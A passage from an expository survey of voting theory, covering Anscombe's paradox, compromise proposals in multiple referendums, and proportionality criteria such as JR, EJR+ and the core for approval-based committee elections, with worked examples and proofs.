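**Anscombe's paradox** occurs when the outcome of issue-wise majority loses a vote against its exact opposite. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) defines **Ostrogorski's paradox** more broadly, requiring only that issue-wise majority lose to some other outcome. If the example gains a fourth proposition that everyone votes for, the outcome becomes 1111. This beats 0000, because voters 1 to 3 now agree with each outcome on two issues and abstain. But it loses by three votes to two against 0001, which keeps the fourth proposition and reverses the other three.

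If all voters share the same weights for the issues, a Condorcet winner among outcomes must follow the majority on every issue. When an outcome goes against the majority on some issue, reversing that one decision produces an outcome that beats it head-to-head, since the two differ only on that issue. If Ostrogorski's paradox occurs with an odd number of voters, there is no Condorcet winner.

Baharav and colleagues prove that deciding whether a Condorcet winner exists is co-NP-hard, even with equal weights. They find this somewhat reassuring, because anyone who wanted to overturn the result would also struggle to find an outcome that beats it. But with ten propositions there are only 1,024 outcomes, so a computer can try them all.

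They also study a condition that rules the paradox out. Voters have **single-switch** preferences if the issues can be ordered, with some reworded as their negations, so that each voter says yes to an unbroken run of issues starting at one end. For example, a left-wing voter might accept every measure up to some point on a left–right scale and reject the rest. With shared weights, issue-wise majority is then always a Condorcet winner. The condition can be tested in time proportional to the size of the table of ballots. But a random table almost never satisfies it when there are many voters and issues, so the condition is useful only where opinions follow one dominant dimension.

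### The rule of three-fourths

Large majorities also prevent Anscombe's paradox. Carl Wagner proved in 1983 that it cannot occur if the majorities across the issues average at least three quarters of the voters.

The argument relies on counting agreements between voters and the outcome in two ways. Counted by issue, the share of agreements is the average size of the majority. If everyone takes a side on every issue and the paradox occurs, more than half of the voters agree with the outcome on less than half of the issues. The remaining voters, fewer than half, can agree with it on every issue at most. Counted by voter, the share of agreements is therefore below ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾, so the paradox cannot occur if the average majority is three quarters or more. In the example above, the average majority is only 60%.

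Fritsch and Wattenhofer (2022), in *The Price of Majority Support*, give the exact threshold for t issues. The paradox cannot occur if the average majority exceeds

1/2 + ⌊(t − 1)/2⌋ / (2t)

where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down. That is two thirds for three issues and about 73% for eleven, and it approaches 75% as the number of issues grows.

Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2023), in *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote*, suggest that this is one reason why some constitutional amendments need a three-quarters majority. That explanation seems weak, since the rule concerns an average over many issues and an amendment is usually a single question. They also cite a result that the paradox does not occur if every two voters disagree on less than √2 − 1 (about 41.4%) of the issues.

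### Finding a proposal that most voters support

When issue-wise majority would lose a final vote, one option is to look for a similar proposal that would win. Anyone who opposes a proposal supports its opposite, so one of the two wins or ties. The difficulty is finding a winning proposal that stays close to what the majority wants on each issue. In Anscombe's example, 110 goes against the majority on only one issue and wins by four votes to one.

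Fritsch and Wattenhofer measure the loss in two ways, one of which is the number of issues on which the proposal follows the majority. With t issues, there is always a proposal with majority support that follows the majority on at least ⌈(t + 1)/2⌉ of them, where ⌈x⌉ means x rounded up. For 11 issues, that is six. No larger number can be guaranteed for every election.

An election with 21 voters and 11 issues shows why it cannot be seven. Suppose 11 voters each say yes to a different issue and no to the other ten, while the other 10 voters say yes to everything. Every issue then gets 11 yes votes out of 21. But a proposal that accepts seven or more issues agrees with each single-issue voter on at most five, so those 11 voters, a majority, oppose it.

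Those majorities are as thin as possible, so going against five of them is less drastic than it sounds. The other measure takes this into account by counting all agreements between voters and the proposal, as a share of the agreements under issue-wise majority. In the five-voter example, 110 has 8 agreements and 111 has 9, so the share is 89%. For three issues, Fritsch and Wattenhofer prove that some proposal with majority support always reaches at least five sixths, about 83%, and that no higher share can be guaranteed.

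For more issues, the exact guaranteed share is unknown. As the number of issues grows, it provably cannot stay above 2√6 − 4, or about 90%. Numerical bounds are tighter, putting the share between about 69% and 79% with 999 issues and between about 64% and 88% with nine.

Constantinescu and Wattenhofer built on the result that a good compromise exists and gave a method for finding one. In their proof, they consider all proposals that follow the majority on more than half of the issues. The table applies their argument to the five-voter example.

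| Proposal | Agreements minus disagreements | Supporters minus opponents | Issues won minus lost by the majority | Product of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 101 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 011 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 111 | 3 | −1 | 3 | −3 |
| Average | 1.5 | | | 1.5 |

The average of the first column of numbers is never negative, because these proposals lean towards the majority on each issue. The average of the last column always equals it, which we can prove one voter at a time. If we reverse a proposal's decisions on the issues a voter says no to, the margin by which she agrees with it and the margin by which it follows the majority swap. Pairing up proposals in this way, with a similar reversal when the two margins have opposite signs, shows that each voter contributes the same amount to both averages. So the products in the last column cannot all be negative. Since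 the majority wins more issues than it loses in every one of these proposals, at least one of them must have at least as many supporters as opponents.

Such a proposal differs from issue-wise majority on at most ⌊(t − 1)/2⌋ issues, and a polynomial-time algorithm finds one. Unless the voters split evenly on every issue, some such proposal has strictly more supporters than opponents. Finding the closest compromise is much harder, since it is NP-hard even to tell whether a proposal can differ on one issue fewer than the guarantee allows. This difficulty matters little for a ballot of ten propositions.

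Another approach picks the proposal with the most supporters, regardless of how close it is to the majority on each issue. Laffond and Lainé (2011), in *Searching for a Compromise in Multiple Referendum*, call such a proposal an approval compromise. The two approaches agree in the five-voter example, where the proposals 110, 101 and 011 each have four supporters and no proposal has five.

#### Unequal weights

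All these results assume that issues have equal weight, which is convenient but not very realistic. Baharav and colleagues extend them to two kinds of weight. If all voters share the same weights, little changes. There is always a proposal that has at least as many supporters as opponents, and the issues on which it differs from issue-wise majority carry less than half of the total weight.

The guarantee no longer holds if each voter has her own weights. Suppose nine voters decide two issues, and all of them want yes on the second. Four voters put 90% of their weight on the first issue and want yes on it. The other five put 60% on it and want no. The weighted majority on the first issue is for yes, by 3.6 to 3.0. But five of the nine voters oppose any proposal with yes on that issue. Every proposal with majority support therefore goes against the weighted majority on an issue that carries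 73% of the average voter's weight.

The size of the problem depends on ℓ, the average weight of the heaviest issue. A compromise always exists whose departures from the weighted majority have a total average weight of at most

- 1/2 + ℓ/2, if ℓ is below 1/3;
- 1 − ℓ, if ℓ is between 1/3 and 1/2;
- ℓ, if ℓ is above 1/2.

To reach these bounds, Baharav and colleagues split the issues into two bundles of roughly equal weight. They consider a proposal that follows the majority on the first bundle and goes against it on the second. Either this proposal or its opposite must have enough support. The bounds are exact when ℓ is above 1/2 or equal to 1/3, 1/5, 1/7 and so on, and Baharav and colleagues conjecture that they are exact for every ℓ.

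However, the example depends partly on what "majority" means. By a simple head count, the first proposition fails by five votes to four, and nobody would call a final vote to overturn that. The conflict arises only if intense voters count for more on single issues but not in the final vote. The rule of three-fourths still holds under both kinds of weight if the average weighted majority replaces the ordinary one. With shared weights, a majority of at least three quarters on every issue also rules out Ostrogorski's paradox.

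### Voting on bundles, voting in sequence and revising votes

Other remedies change how people vote. The table compares three of them on two earlier examples with identical ballots. In the first, the city can afford only two of its three projects. In the second, the voters care most about different issues.

| Method | City projects | Different weights | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue by issue | 111, everyone's last choice | 111, although all prefer 000 | none |
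| Vote on bundles | tie between 110, 101 and 011 | the same tie | too many bundles, thin support for the winner |
| Vote in sequence | 110, if project 1 comes first and project 3 last | 111 | the order affects the result |
| Revise votes | 110, 101 or 011, depending on who gives way | 111 | repeated rounds that may not settle |

Voting on bundles lets people vote for whole combinations. If the combination with the most votes wins, it is always somebody's favourite, which guarantees efficiency by Özkal-Sanver and Sanver's first theorem. But an efficient outcome can still share the gains unequally. With different weights, electing 110 gives voter 1 a satisfaction of 5 and the others 1 each, while 000 would give all three voters 3.

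The number of bundles is a bigger obstacle, since seventeen proposals make 131,072 of them. In the Los Angeles ballots of 1990, the most common combination apart from abstaining on everything was "no" to all 28 propositions, cast on 1.72% of the ballots. A vote on bundles could have let that small group reject the 11 propositions that had a majority in the county. Brams and colleagues discuss letting people approve several combinations or rank them, which might produce a more popular winner but would take voters still more effort.

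**Voting in sequence** means announcing each result before the next vote. In the city, projects 1 and 2 pass, and everyone then rejects project 3, because all three voters prefer 110 to 111. The final vote is always a choice between two complete outcomes. If people vote for the one they prefer, the winner beats or ties the other, so it can't be a Condorcet loser or everybody's last choice. Lacy and Niou reach the same conclusion.

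The result depends on the order of the votes, though. If the city votes on project 1 last, that project fails instead, so whoever sets the agenda can decide which voter gets her favourite pair. If preferences are separable, earlier results give nobody a reason to change her vote, so the voters with different weights still end up at 111.

**Revising votes** means publishing provisional results and letting people change their ballots. In the city, voter 1 could avoid 111 by withdrawing her support for project 1, which leaves 011. That is better for her than the tax rise, but it is voter 3's favourite outcome, so each voter would rather wait for someone else to change their vote. Simulations and laboratory experiments have found that revision can improve results and prevent some of the paradoxes, but the process may never reach a stable result. Revision doesn't help the voters with different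 weights, because each already votes against the proposition she minds most, and changing either of her other votes would only make her worse off.

Lacy and Niou find that vote-trading, like voting in sequence, prevents the worst outcomes. But a trade between two voters can hurt a third. Suppose voter 1 agrees to oppose issue 2 if voter 2 opposes issue 3. The outcome becomes 100, which raises the satisfaction of voters 1 and 2 from 2 to 4 and cuts voter 3's from 2 to 0. Only a deal among all three leads to 000. Legislators can make such deals and check that the others keep them, whereas nobody can check this in a secret ballot with a million voters. Lacy and Niou conclude that legislatures suit both trading and sequential voting better than referendums do.

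## When is a group of voters entitled to a seat on a single committee?

Electing the candidates with the most approvals can leave 40% of the voters with no winner they approve, as it did with the board of three women and two men. Whether those voters have a fair complaint depends on how large a group must be to be entitled to a seat.

A group of voters is usually considered entitled to a seat if it contains at least one k-th of the voters, where k is the number of seats. With n voters, that is n/k, which theorists call the **Hare quota**. *Computational Complexity of Strong and Average Justified Representation* (Ai and Tao, 2026) gives an example with 150 voters and three seats, so the quota is 50. A hundred voters approve one list of candidates and the other 50 approve a different list, so the groups' proportional shares are two seats and one.

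If n voters split into separate groups of at least n/k each, there are at most k groups, so k seats are enough to give each group one. This would almost answer the question if every voter belonged to one party. With approval ballots, though, groups overlap and are not known in advance. A definition of fairness therefore has to specify how to identify the groups from the ballots and what counts as a group having a seat.

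### Justified representation

A group's size alone can't entitle it to a seat, because no candidate can represent voters who approve nobody in common. **Justified representation** (JR) therefore requires that if at least n/k voters all approve the same candidate, at least one of them approves a winner.

JR requires an approved winner for only one member of the group because it is sometimes impossible to give one to every member. Ai and Tao describe six voters who fill two seats, so n/k = 3. Voters 1, 2 and 3 approve x, voters 3, 4 and 5 approve y, and voters 5, 6 and 1 approve z. Each candidate's supporters form a large enough group, and every voter belongs to at least one of these groups. But voters 2, 4 and 6 each approve only one candidate, and no two of them approve the same one, so two winners can't satisfy everyone. Any two of the three candidates satisfy JR, because only one voter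 is left without an approved winner.

### Groups that deserve several seats

JR never guarantees a group more than one approved winner, however large the group is. *Reconfiguring Proportional Committees* (Dong, Frank and colleagues, 2025) shows why this is too little with an election in which nine voters fill three seats, so n/k is again 3.

| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 1 | {a} |
| 2, 3 | {a, b} |
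| 4, 5, 6, 7 | {c, d, e} |
| 8, 9 | {c, d, f} |

Voters 1 to 3 all approve a and can claim one seat. Voters 4 to 9 make up two thirds of the electorate and all approve both c and d, so they can reasonably claim two. The next table compares four possible committees.

| Committee | Approved winners of voters 1, 2, 3 | Approved winners of voters 4–7 | Approved winners of voters 8, 9 | JR | PJR | EJR |
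|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {c, d, e} | 0, 0, 0 | 3 each | 2 each | no | no | no |
| {a, b, e} | 1, 2, 2 | 1 each | 0 each | yes | no | no |
| {b, e, f} | 0, 1, 1 | 1 each | 1 each | yes | yes | no |
| {a, c, d} | 1, 1, 1 | 2 each | 2 each | yes | yes | yes |

The committee {a, b, e} meets JR because only voters 8 and 9 have no approved winner, and two voters are fewer than three. Yet the larger group has one seat and the smaller group has two. To rule this out, call a group of voters S **ℓ-cohesive** if it contains at least ℓ × n/k voters and they have at least ℓ approved candidates in common. Voters 4 to 9 are 2-cohesive. **Proportional justified representation** (PJR) requires that the members of every ℓ-cohesive group together approve at least ℓ winners:

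|W ∩ ⋃_{i ∈ S} A_i| ≥ ℓ

Under {a, b, e}, voters 4 to 9 together approve only e, so the committee fails PJR.

The committee {b, e, f} passes, because voters 4 to 7 approve e and voters 8 and 9 approve f. That makes two winners for the group as a whole, but each member has only one, although c and d would have given every member two. **Extended justified representation** (EJR) closes this gap. It requires that in every ℓ-cohesive group S, for every ℓ, some single member i approves at least ℓ winners:

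|A_i ∩ W| ≥ ℓ

Any committee that meets EJR also meets PJR, because if one member of a group approves ℓ winners, the group's members together approve at least ℓ. A committee that meets PJR also meets JR, which is PJR with ℓ = 1.

EJR again directly guarantees representation to only one member, but it implies more. Suppose an ℓ-cohesive group has exactly ℓ × n/k voters. After we set aside a member with at least ℓ winners, the rest are still numerous enough to be (ℓ − 1)-cohesive, so one of them has at least ℓ − 1. We can keep removing members in this way until fewer than (ℓ − 1) × n/k remain, then repeat the argument with ℓ − 2, and so on. The members' average satisfaction is therefore at least (ℓ − 1)/2.

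### Why theorists now often prefer EJR+

PJR and EJR depend on voters approving several of the same candidates, so a small difference between two ballots can remove a group's claim. Suppose four voters fill four seats. Voter 1 approves {p, r}, voter 2 approves {p, s}, and voters 3 and 4 approve {t, u}. The committee {r, s, t, u} meets EJR, since voters 1 and 2 share only one candidate and each has one approved winner. But replacing r with p would be better, because voter 2 would gain a second approved winner and voter 1 would still have one.

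**EJR+**, which Markus Brill and Jannik Peters proposed in 2023, drops EJR's requirement that the group share ℓ candidates. A committee fails EJR+ if, for some ℓ, there is a group of at least ℓ × n/k voters who all approve the same losing candidate and none of whom approves ℓ winners. In the example, the committee fails because voters 1 and 2 are numerous enough for ℓ = 2, both approve the losing candidate p, and neither approves two winners. EJR+ implies EJR because if an ℓ-cohesive group's shared candidates all win, each member has at least ℓ winners, and if one of those candidates loses, EJR+ guarantees that some member has at least ℓ winners. PJR has a similar stronger version, PJR+.

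In *An Axiomatic Analysis of Proportionality Notions in Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting*, Dong and Peters (2026) defend the newer criteria on the grounds of monotonicity, meaning that a proportional committee should still count as proportional after one of its members gains approvals. EJR fails this test. Suppose voters 1 and 2 approve {p, r, s, t}, voter 3 approves {p, r, u}, and the committee is {s, t, u}. All three voters approve p and r, so EJR requires at least one of them to approve two winners, and voters 1 and 2 do. If voter 3 then also approves s, the voters share three candidates, and EJR requires at least one of them to approve three winners. Each approves only two, so the committee no longer meets EJR. The committee fails EJR+ even before this change, since all three voters approve the unelected candidate p and none approves three winners.

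Dong and Peters also prove that any criterion that meets four mild conditions is at least as strict as PJR+. One condition is monotonicity. Another is that when voters vote for parties, each party gets at least its proportional share of seats, rounded down, so a party with 31% of the votes gets at least three seats out of ten. The other two are that a proportional committee stays proportional if losing candidates withdraw, and that it stays proportional if a voter removes every losing candidate from her ballot.

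The newer criteria are also easier to check. Checking whether a committee meets EJR is coNP-complete, because the cohesive groups are hard to find. To check EJR+, we go through each losing candidate and each ℓ, and count the candidate's supporters who approve fewer than ℓ winners. If any count reaches ℓ × n/k, the committee fails.

### Five rules on the same ballots

The nine-voter election above also shows how five important voting rules work.

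**Approval voting** elects {c, d, e}, since c and d have six approvals each, e has four, a has three, and b and f have two each. None of the candidates approved by voters 1 to 3 are elected.

**Chamberlin–Courant** has to elect a to cover all nine voters, because voter 1 approves nobody else. The other two winners then have to cover voters 4 to 9, which c or d can do alone and e and f can do together. Eight of the 20 possible committees cover all nine voters. A voter's second approved winner adds nothing to the score, so {a, c, d} ties with the other seven, which include {a, e, f} and {a, b, c}.

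Under **Proportional Approval Voting** (PAV), each voter adds 1 point to a committee's score for the first winner they approve, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on. The committee {a, c, d} scores 3 × 1 + 6 × 1.5 = 12, and no committee scores higher. The approval winners {c, d, e} score 4 × 11/6 + 2 × 1.5, or about 10.3.

Under **Phragmén's sequential rule**, which the Swedish mathematician Edvard Phragmén devised in the 1890s, voters buy seats for the candidates they support. Every voter starts with nothing and receives 1 unit of money per unit of time, and each seat costs 1. As soon as a candidate's supporters have 1 between them, they buy her a seat and their balances drop to zero. At time 1/6, the six supporters of c buy her a seat (d ties with c, and we break the tie in favour of c). At time 1/3, these six voters have 1/6 each again and buy a seat for d. Voters 1 to 3 have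 spent nothing and have 1/3 each, so they buy a seat for a at the same time. The winners are {a, c, d}.

Dominik Peters and Piotr Skowron introduced the **method of equal shares** in 2020. Each voter receives her whole budget, k/n, at the start, and a seat again costs 1. A candidate's supporters split the price equally, except that anyone who can't afford her part pays whatever she has left. At each step, the rule elects the candidate for whom the largest individual payment is smallest. Here everyone starts with 1/3. Electing c costs each of her six supporters 1/6, and electing d uses up what they have left. Voters 1 to 3 then spend 1/3 each on a, so the winners are again {a, c, d}. Sometimes seats are still empty when the voters can't afford any more candidates. One way to fill them is to continue with Phragmén's rule, starting from the leftover budgets.

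Phragmén's rule and equal shares are similar, but they can elect different committees. Lackner and Skowron give an example with eight voters and three seats. Three voters approve {c, d}, two approve {a, b}, two approve {a, c} and one approves {b, d}. Under both rules, c wins first and her five supporters pay 1/5 each. The next seat is between a and b. Two of a's four supporters have already paid for c, while none of b's three supporters have paid anything. Under Phragmén's rule, b wins the seat because her supporters have enough money at time 1/3, and a's wouldn't until 0.35. Under equal shares, a wins it because the two who paid for c put in their remaining 0.175 each, so her other two supporters need only 0.325 each, compared with 1/3 for each of b's. The final committee is {b, c, d} under Phragmén's rule and {a, c, d} under equal shares.

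### Why Chamberlin–Courant meets JR and PAV meets EJR+

Chamberlin–Courant maximises the number of voters who approve at least one winner, and any committee that does this satisfies JR. Suppose a committee W fails JR, so that at least n/k voters all approve the same candidate c but no winner. Then at most n − n/k voters approve a winner. For each of the k winners, count the voters who approve her and no other winner. These counts add up to at most n − n/k, so some winner w has a count of at most (n − n/k)/k, which is less than n/k. Replacing w with c takes the only approved winner from fewer than n/k voters and gives one to at least n/k others, so W does not maximise the number of voters who approve a winner.

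Finding the best Chamberlin–Courant committee is NP-hard, but JR doesn't require the best one. A greedy version fills the seats one at a time, always choosing the candidate approved by the most voters who don't yet have an approved winner. If the resulting committee failed JR, some losing candidate would have had at least n/k such voters at every step. Each of the k winners would then have given at least n/k more voters an approved winner, so all n voters would have one, which contradicts the failure of JR.

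The argument that PAV satisfies EJR+ also uses a swap (Becker, Greger and Peters, 2026, *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections*). If a PAV committee fails EJR+, then at least ℓ × n/k voters approve the same losing candidate c, and each of them approves at most ℓ − 1 winners.

- Add c to the committee. A voter with x winners contributes 1/(x + 1) more points if she approves c, and for each voter in the group this is at least 1/ℓ. The score rises by at least ℓ × n/k × 1/ℓ = n/k.
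- The committee now has k + 1 members, so one must go. For a voter who approves x of them, removing any one of these x costs 1/x points. Over all possible removals, her losses add up to exactly 1 if x is positive and to 0 otherwise. The losses of all voters add up to at most n, so some member's removal costs at most n/(k + 1).

After both steps, the committee has k members again and its score has risen by at least n/k − n/(k + 1), which is positive. This contradicts the assumption that the original committee had the highest score.

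The same reasoning also shows that PAV guarantees an ℓ-cohesive group an average satisfaction of more than ℓ − 1. Phragmén's rule and equal shares guarantee only about half that average.

### The core

EJR and EJR+ protect only voters who agree on some candidate. The **core**, a concept from cooperative game theory, protects every group. A group of voters S can claim |S| × k/n seats, rounded down. If it could fill them with a set of candidates T so that every member had more approved candidates in T than in the elected committee W, the group would have reason to reject W. A committee is in the core if no group can do this, which means that no S and T meet both conditions:

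|S| ≥ |T| × n/k, and |A_i ∩ T| > |A_i ∩ W| for every i in S

Every committee in the core meets EJR, because if every member of an ℓ-cohesive group approved fewer than ℓ winners, the group could choose ℓ of its shared candidates as T.

An example from Becker and colleagues shows that PAV can choose a committee outside the core. Four voters fill eight seats, so each voter's share is two seats. Voter 1 approves {a, b, c}, voter 2 approves {a, b, d}, and voters 3 and 4 both approve {e, f, g, h, i, j}. One of the tied PAV committees is {a, b, e, f, g, h, i, j}, which gives voters 1 and 2 two winners each. Together they are entitled to four seats, which they could use to elect a, b, c and d and get three winners each. The committee still satisfies EJR+, because only voter 1 approves c, only voter 2 approves d, and each alone is entitled to only the two winners she already has.

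EJR+ therefore doesn't guarantee the core, nor does the core guarantee EJR+. In the earlier election with ballots {p, r}, {p, s}, {t, u} and {t, u}, the committee {r, s, t, u} fails EJR+ but is in the core. Voters 1 and 2 can together claim two seats, but they would need three to get two approved candidates each.

Aziz, Brill and colleagues, who introduced JR and EJR, also asked whether every election has a committee in the core. The question stayed open for almost a decade. *The Core of Approval-Based Committee Elections with Few Seats* (Peters, 2025) proved that PAV committees are always in the core when there are at most seven seats, and that with eight seats at least one of the tied PAV committees is. *On the Edge of Core (Non-)Emptiness* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, December 2025) still called the general question a major open problem and noted that every known rule sometimes picks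 a committee outside the core. *Core Existence in Approval-Based Committee Elections with up to Seven Voter Types* (Becker, Greger and Peters, May 2026) proved that a core committee exists whenever voters cast at most seven different ballots, however many people cast each one.

In September 2026, the same three researchers proved that a committee in the core always exists and gave a polynomial-time method for finding one. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, found the voting rule and the proof in a long session with them. The theorem has a computer-checked proof in Lean. A version of it also holds for the slightly smaller **Droop quota**, n/(k + 1), if a group must exceed its quota to claim a seat.

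The proof uses payments, much as equal shares does. Each voter has a budget of 1. She pays part of it to winners she approves and keeps the rest in reserve. A committee is in the core if there are payments such that:

- each voter's reserve is at least as large as any single payment she makes;
- the supporters of any losing candidate have less than n/k in reserve between them;
- no winner receives more than n/k.

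To see why, suppose a group S prefers T. Suppose each member keeps her payments to the winners who are also in T, and offers her whole reserve to each newcomer in T she approves. She approves more candidates in T than in W, so the newcomers she approves outnumber the winners she gives up by at least one. Her reserve is no smaller than any of her payments, so her offers cover the payments she withdraws, with at least one full reserve to spare. The payments she keeps and her offers therefore add up to at least 1, and the group's total is at least |S|. But each winner in T receives at most n/k from the group, and each newcomer is offered less than n/k. The group's total is therefore less than |T| × n/k, so the group is too small to claim |T| seats.

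PAV nearly provides such payments. If a voter with x winners pays 1/(x + 1) to each and keeps 1/(x + 1), a PAV committee meets the first two conditions. It can fail the third, as in the four-voter example, where voters 1 and 2 each pay 1/3 to a, who receives 2/3, more than n/k = 1/2. Becker and colleagues' **harmonic entropy rule** chooses the committee and the payments together. It favours committees whose supporters can split their budgets evenly without paying any winner more than n/k. When even splits are possible, the score is the same as under PAV, and the swap argument still works.

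### Choosing between the rules

The table lists the strongest guarantee that each rule always meets, from JR through PJR and EJR to EJR+.

| Rule | Guarantee | Always in the core | Committee monotone | Polynomial time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval voting | none | no | yes | yes |
| Chamberlin–Courant | JR | no | no | not unless P = NP |
| Greedy Chamberlin–Courant | JR | no | yes | yes |
| PAV | EJR+ | only up to 7 seats | no | not unless P = NP |
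| Phragmén's sequential rule | PJR | no | yes | yes |
| Method of equal shares | EJR+ | no | no | yes |
| Harmonic entropy rule | EJR+ | yes | no | not unless P = NP |

#### Computing cost

The swap argument works for any committee whose PAV score no single swap can raise by much, so we don't need to find the highest-scoring committee, which is NP-hard. We can start from any committee and keep making swaps that raise the score by at least some threshold, until none remain. Kraiczy and Elkind (2024), in *A Lower Bound for Local Search Proportional Approval Voting*, report that a threshold of n/k² preserves EJR. This threshold also limits the number of swaps, because the score can't exceed n × (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/k). With ten seats, the search makes at most 292 swaps. A similar search finds a committee in the core.

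The threshold can stop the search early, though. Kraiczy and Elkind give an example with 90 voters and three seats, where 56 voters approve {a, b, c}, 28 approve {d, e} and six approve only themselves. If the search starts at {a, b, c}, replacing c with d would gain 28 − 56/3, or about 9.3 points, just under the threshold of 10, so the search stops and the 28 voters get nothing. EJR allows this because they are two short of the quota, but full PAV would give them a seat. Without a threshold, the search may need more than polynomially many swaps in the worst case.

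*Jointly Satisfying Pareto Optimality and Justified Representation is NP-Hard* (Dong, 2026) proves that finding a committee that meets both JR and Pareto efficiency is NP-hard. So unless P = NP, fast rules that guarantee JR, such as equal shares and Phragmén's rule, must sometimes elect a committee when another would be better for some voters and worse for none. PAV and the harmonic entropy rule always elect Pareto-efficient committees.

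#### Two ideas of proportionality

Equal shares and PAV both meet EJR+, but they choose different committees in the example with four voters and eight seats. Under equal shares, each voter has a budget of 2. Voters 1 and 2 buy a and b together, each paying 1/2 per seat, and then one spends her remaining 1 on c and the other on d. Voters 3 and 4 buy four of their six shared candidates. Each pair gets four seats, and Phragmén's rule gives the same result. This committee has a PAV score of about 7.83. The committees tied for the highest PAV score, 7.9, give voters 3 and 4 five or six seats, because two voters approve each of their candidates, whereas c and d each have only one supporter.

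Peters and Skowron (2020), in *Proportionality and the Limits of Welfarism*, explain the difference as one between influence and satisfaction. Payment-based rules give voters similar influence over who wins, while PAV aims to distribute approved winners fairly. Peters and Skowron prove that no rule that considers only how many approved winners each voter has can always choose a committee in the core. This result does not apply to the harmonic entropy rule, because it also considers who pays for whom.

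Which idea is better probably depends on what is being chosen. For a parliament, equal influence seems the more natural aim, since voters 1 and 2 are half the electorate. For films on a flight, it is harder to justify choosing a film for one passenger over a film for two.

#### Adding seats

Committee monotonicity, which requires that adding a seat never removes a current winner, is also hard to combine with proportionality. Of the proportional rules in the table, only Phragmén's has this property, because a larger k lets the purchases continue for longer without changing the earlier ones. Under equal shares, a larger k raises every voter's starting budget, which can change the early winners.

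Phragmén's rule has a weaker guarantee in return. In the earlier election with ten voters (two approve {a}, three {a, c}, three {b, c} and two {b}), PAV elects {a, b} to the two seats. Phragmén's rule elects c first and then a or b, which leaves two voters without a candidate they approve. PJR permits this because a group needs five voters to be entitled to one of two seats.

A committee monotone rule amounts to a ranking, so for the rule to be fair, the top k candidates would have to form a fair committee for every k. For each k, some EJR+ committee still meets EJR+ after one more candidate joins it. Combining these one-candidate extensions into a single ranking is much harder.

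### Can a group have too many seats?

All the criteria so far set a minimum for what a group receives but no maximum, so a group can win far more than its share while every other group gets what it can formally claim. *Beyond Lower Quota* (Baychkov, Lackner and colleagues, 2026) reports simulated elections with ten seats and two groups of 50 voters. Ten candidates were close to the first group and 90 to the second, and each voter approved the ten nearest candidates, so the first group's ballots were identical while the second group's approvals were spread over many candidates. On average, the second group won only 3.5 seats under PAV, 3.4 under Phragmén's rule and between 1.7 and 3.4 under equal shares, depending on how the last seats are filled.

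An objection on the second group's behalf would be hard to make using EJR+, because few of its members approve any one candidate. The result also rewards coordination, since a group can gain seats by telling its members to approve the same ten candidates.

**Sainte-Laguë Approval Voting** reduces the problem by changing PAV's weights to 1, 1/3, 1/5, …, so a voter's first approved winner counts for more relative to later ones. In the simulations, it gave the second group 4.9 seats. It also meets **justified near quota**, which Baychkov and colleagues propose to limit how far each group's representation can rise above or fall below its share. But PAV is the only rule of its type that meets EJR, so Sainte-Laguë Approval Voting can leave a cohesive group with too little representation. Baychkov and colleagues show that EJR+ is compatible with their limits on over-representation if some seats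 may stay empty. Whether a full committee can always meet both is an open question.

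## How can the idea of fair representation be extended to several sub-committees?

For a single committee with k seats and n voters, justified representation (JR) requires that in any group of at least n/k voters who all approve a common candidate, at least one voter approves a member of the committee. When one vote fills several sub-committees, k could be the number of seats in one sub-committee or in all of them together. Aziz and Lee define a criterion for each reading.

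**Intra-wise JR (IW-JR)** applies JR to each sub-committee separately. For every group of voters X and every candidate subset C_j:

if |X| ≥ n/k_j and (⋂_{i ∈ X} A_i) ∩ C_j ≠ ∅, then W_j ∩ ⋃_{i ∈ X} A_i ≠ ∅

If at least n/k_j voters approve a common candidate in C_j, at least one of them must approve a member of the sub-committee W_j. Approving a winner in another sub-committee doesn't satisfy this requirement.

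**Span-wise JR (SW-JR)** treats all the sub-committees as one committee with k members. For every group of voters X:

if |X| ≥ n/k and ⋂_{i ∈ X} A_i ≠ ∅, then W ∩ ⋃_{i ∈ X} A_i ≠ ∅

Here the group has a claim to representation if its members all approve the same candidate in any subset, and an approved winner in any subset, even a different one, meets that claim. With only one candidate subset, both criteria are the same as JR.

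In the board example, with three women and two men to elect, 60 voters approve one slate and 40 approve another. Under IW-JR, a group needs 100/3, or about 33, voters to claim one of the women's seats and 50 to claim one of the men's, so the 40 voters can claim a woman but not a man. Under SW-JR, a group needs 100/5 = 20 voters, so the 40 voters can claim one winner, who may be a woman or a man. Separate approval voting gives the 60 voters all five seats, which violates both criteria.

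### The small election again

In the election with six voters, C_1 has two seats and C_2 has one. The IW-JR threshold is 6/2 = 3 voters for C_1 and 6/1 = 6 for C_2, and the SW-JR threshold is 6/3 = 2.

Under IW-JR, the only group with a claim is voters 3, 4 and 5, who all approve b, so an outcome meets IW-JR exactly when b wins. Under SW-JR, voters 1 and 2 have a claim because both approve a, and any two of voters 3, 4 and 5 have a claim because both approve b. Voters 3 and 4 cast identical ballots, so an outcome meets SW-JR exactly when it contains at least one of a, c1 and c2, and at least one of b and c3.

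| Outcome | Voters with no approved winner | IW-JR | SW-JR |
|---|---|---|---|
| {b, c, c5} | 1, 2 | yes | no |
| {a, c, c3} | 5 | no | yes |
| {b, c, c2} | 1 | yes | yes |

The outcome {a, c, c3} fails IW-JR because voters 3, 4 and 5 have no approved winner in C_1, although b has more approvals than anyone else there. The same outcome meets SW-JR because voters 3 and 4 approve c3 in the other sub-committee. In {b, c, c2}, voters 1 and 2 do not get a, whom they both approve, but electing c2 satisfies their claim because voter 2 approves her.

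Of the 30 possible outcomes, 15 meet IW-JR, 11 meet SW-JR and nine meet both. The nine include {a, b, c3}, which has the most approvals, and {a, b, c5}, which gives every voter an approved winner. {a, b, c3} meets both criteria even though it leaves out voter 6, because one voter is too small a group to be guaranteed representation.

### What IW-JR misses

The threshold for IW-JR depends on how the seats are divided. The table shows the share of voters a group needs to have a claim when there are ten seats.

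| Division of the ten seats | IW-JR | SW-JR |
|---|---|---|
| one committee of ten | 10% | 10% |
| two sub-committees of five | 20% | 10% |
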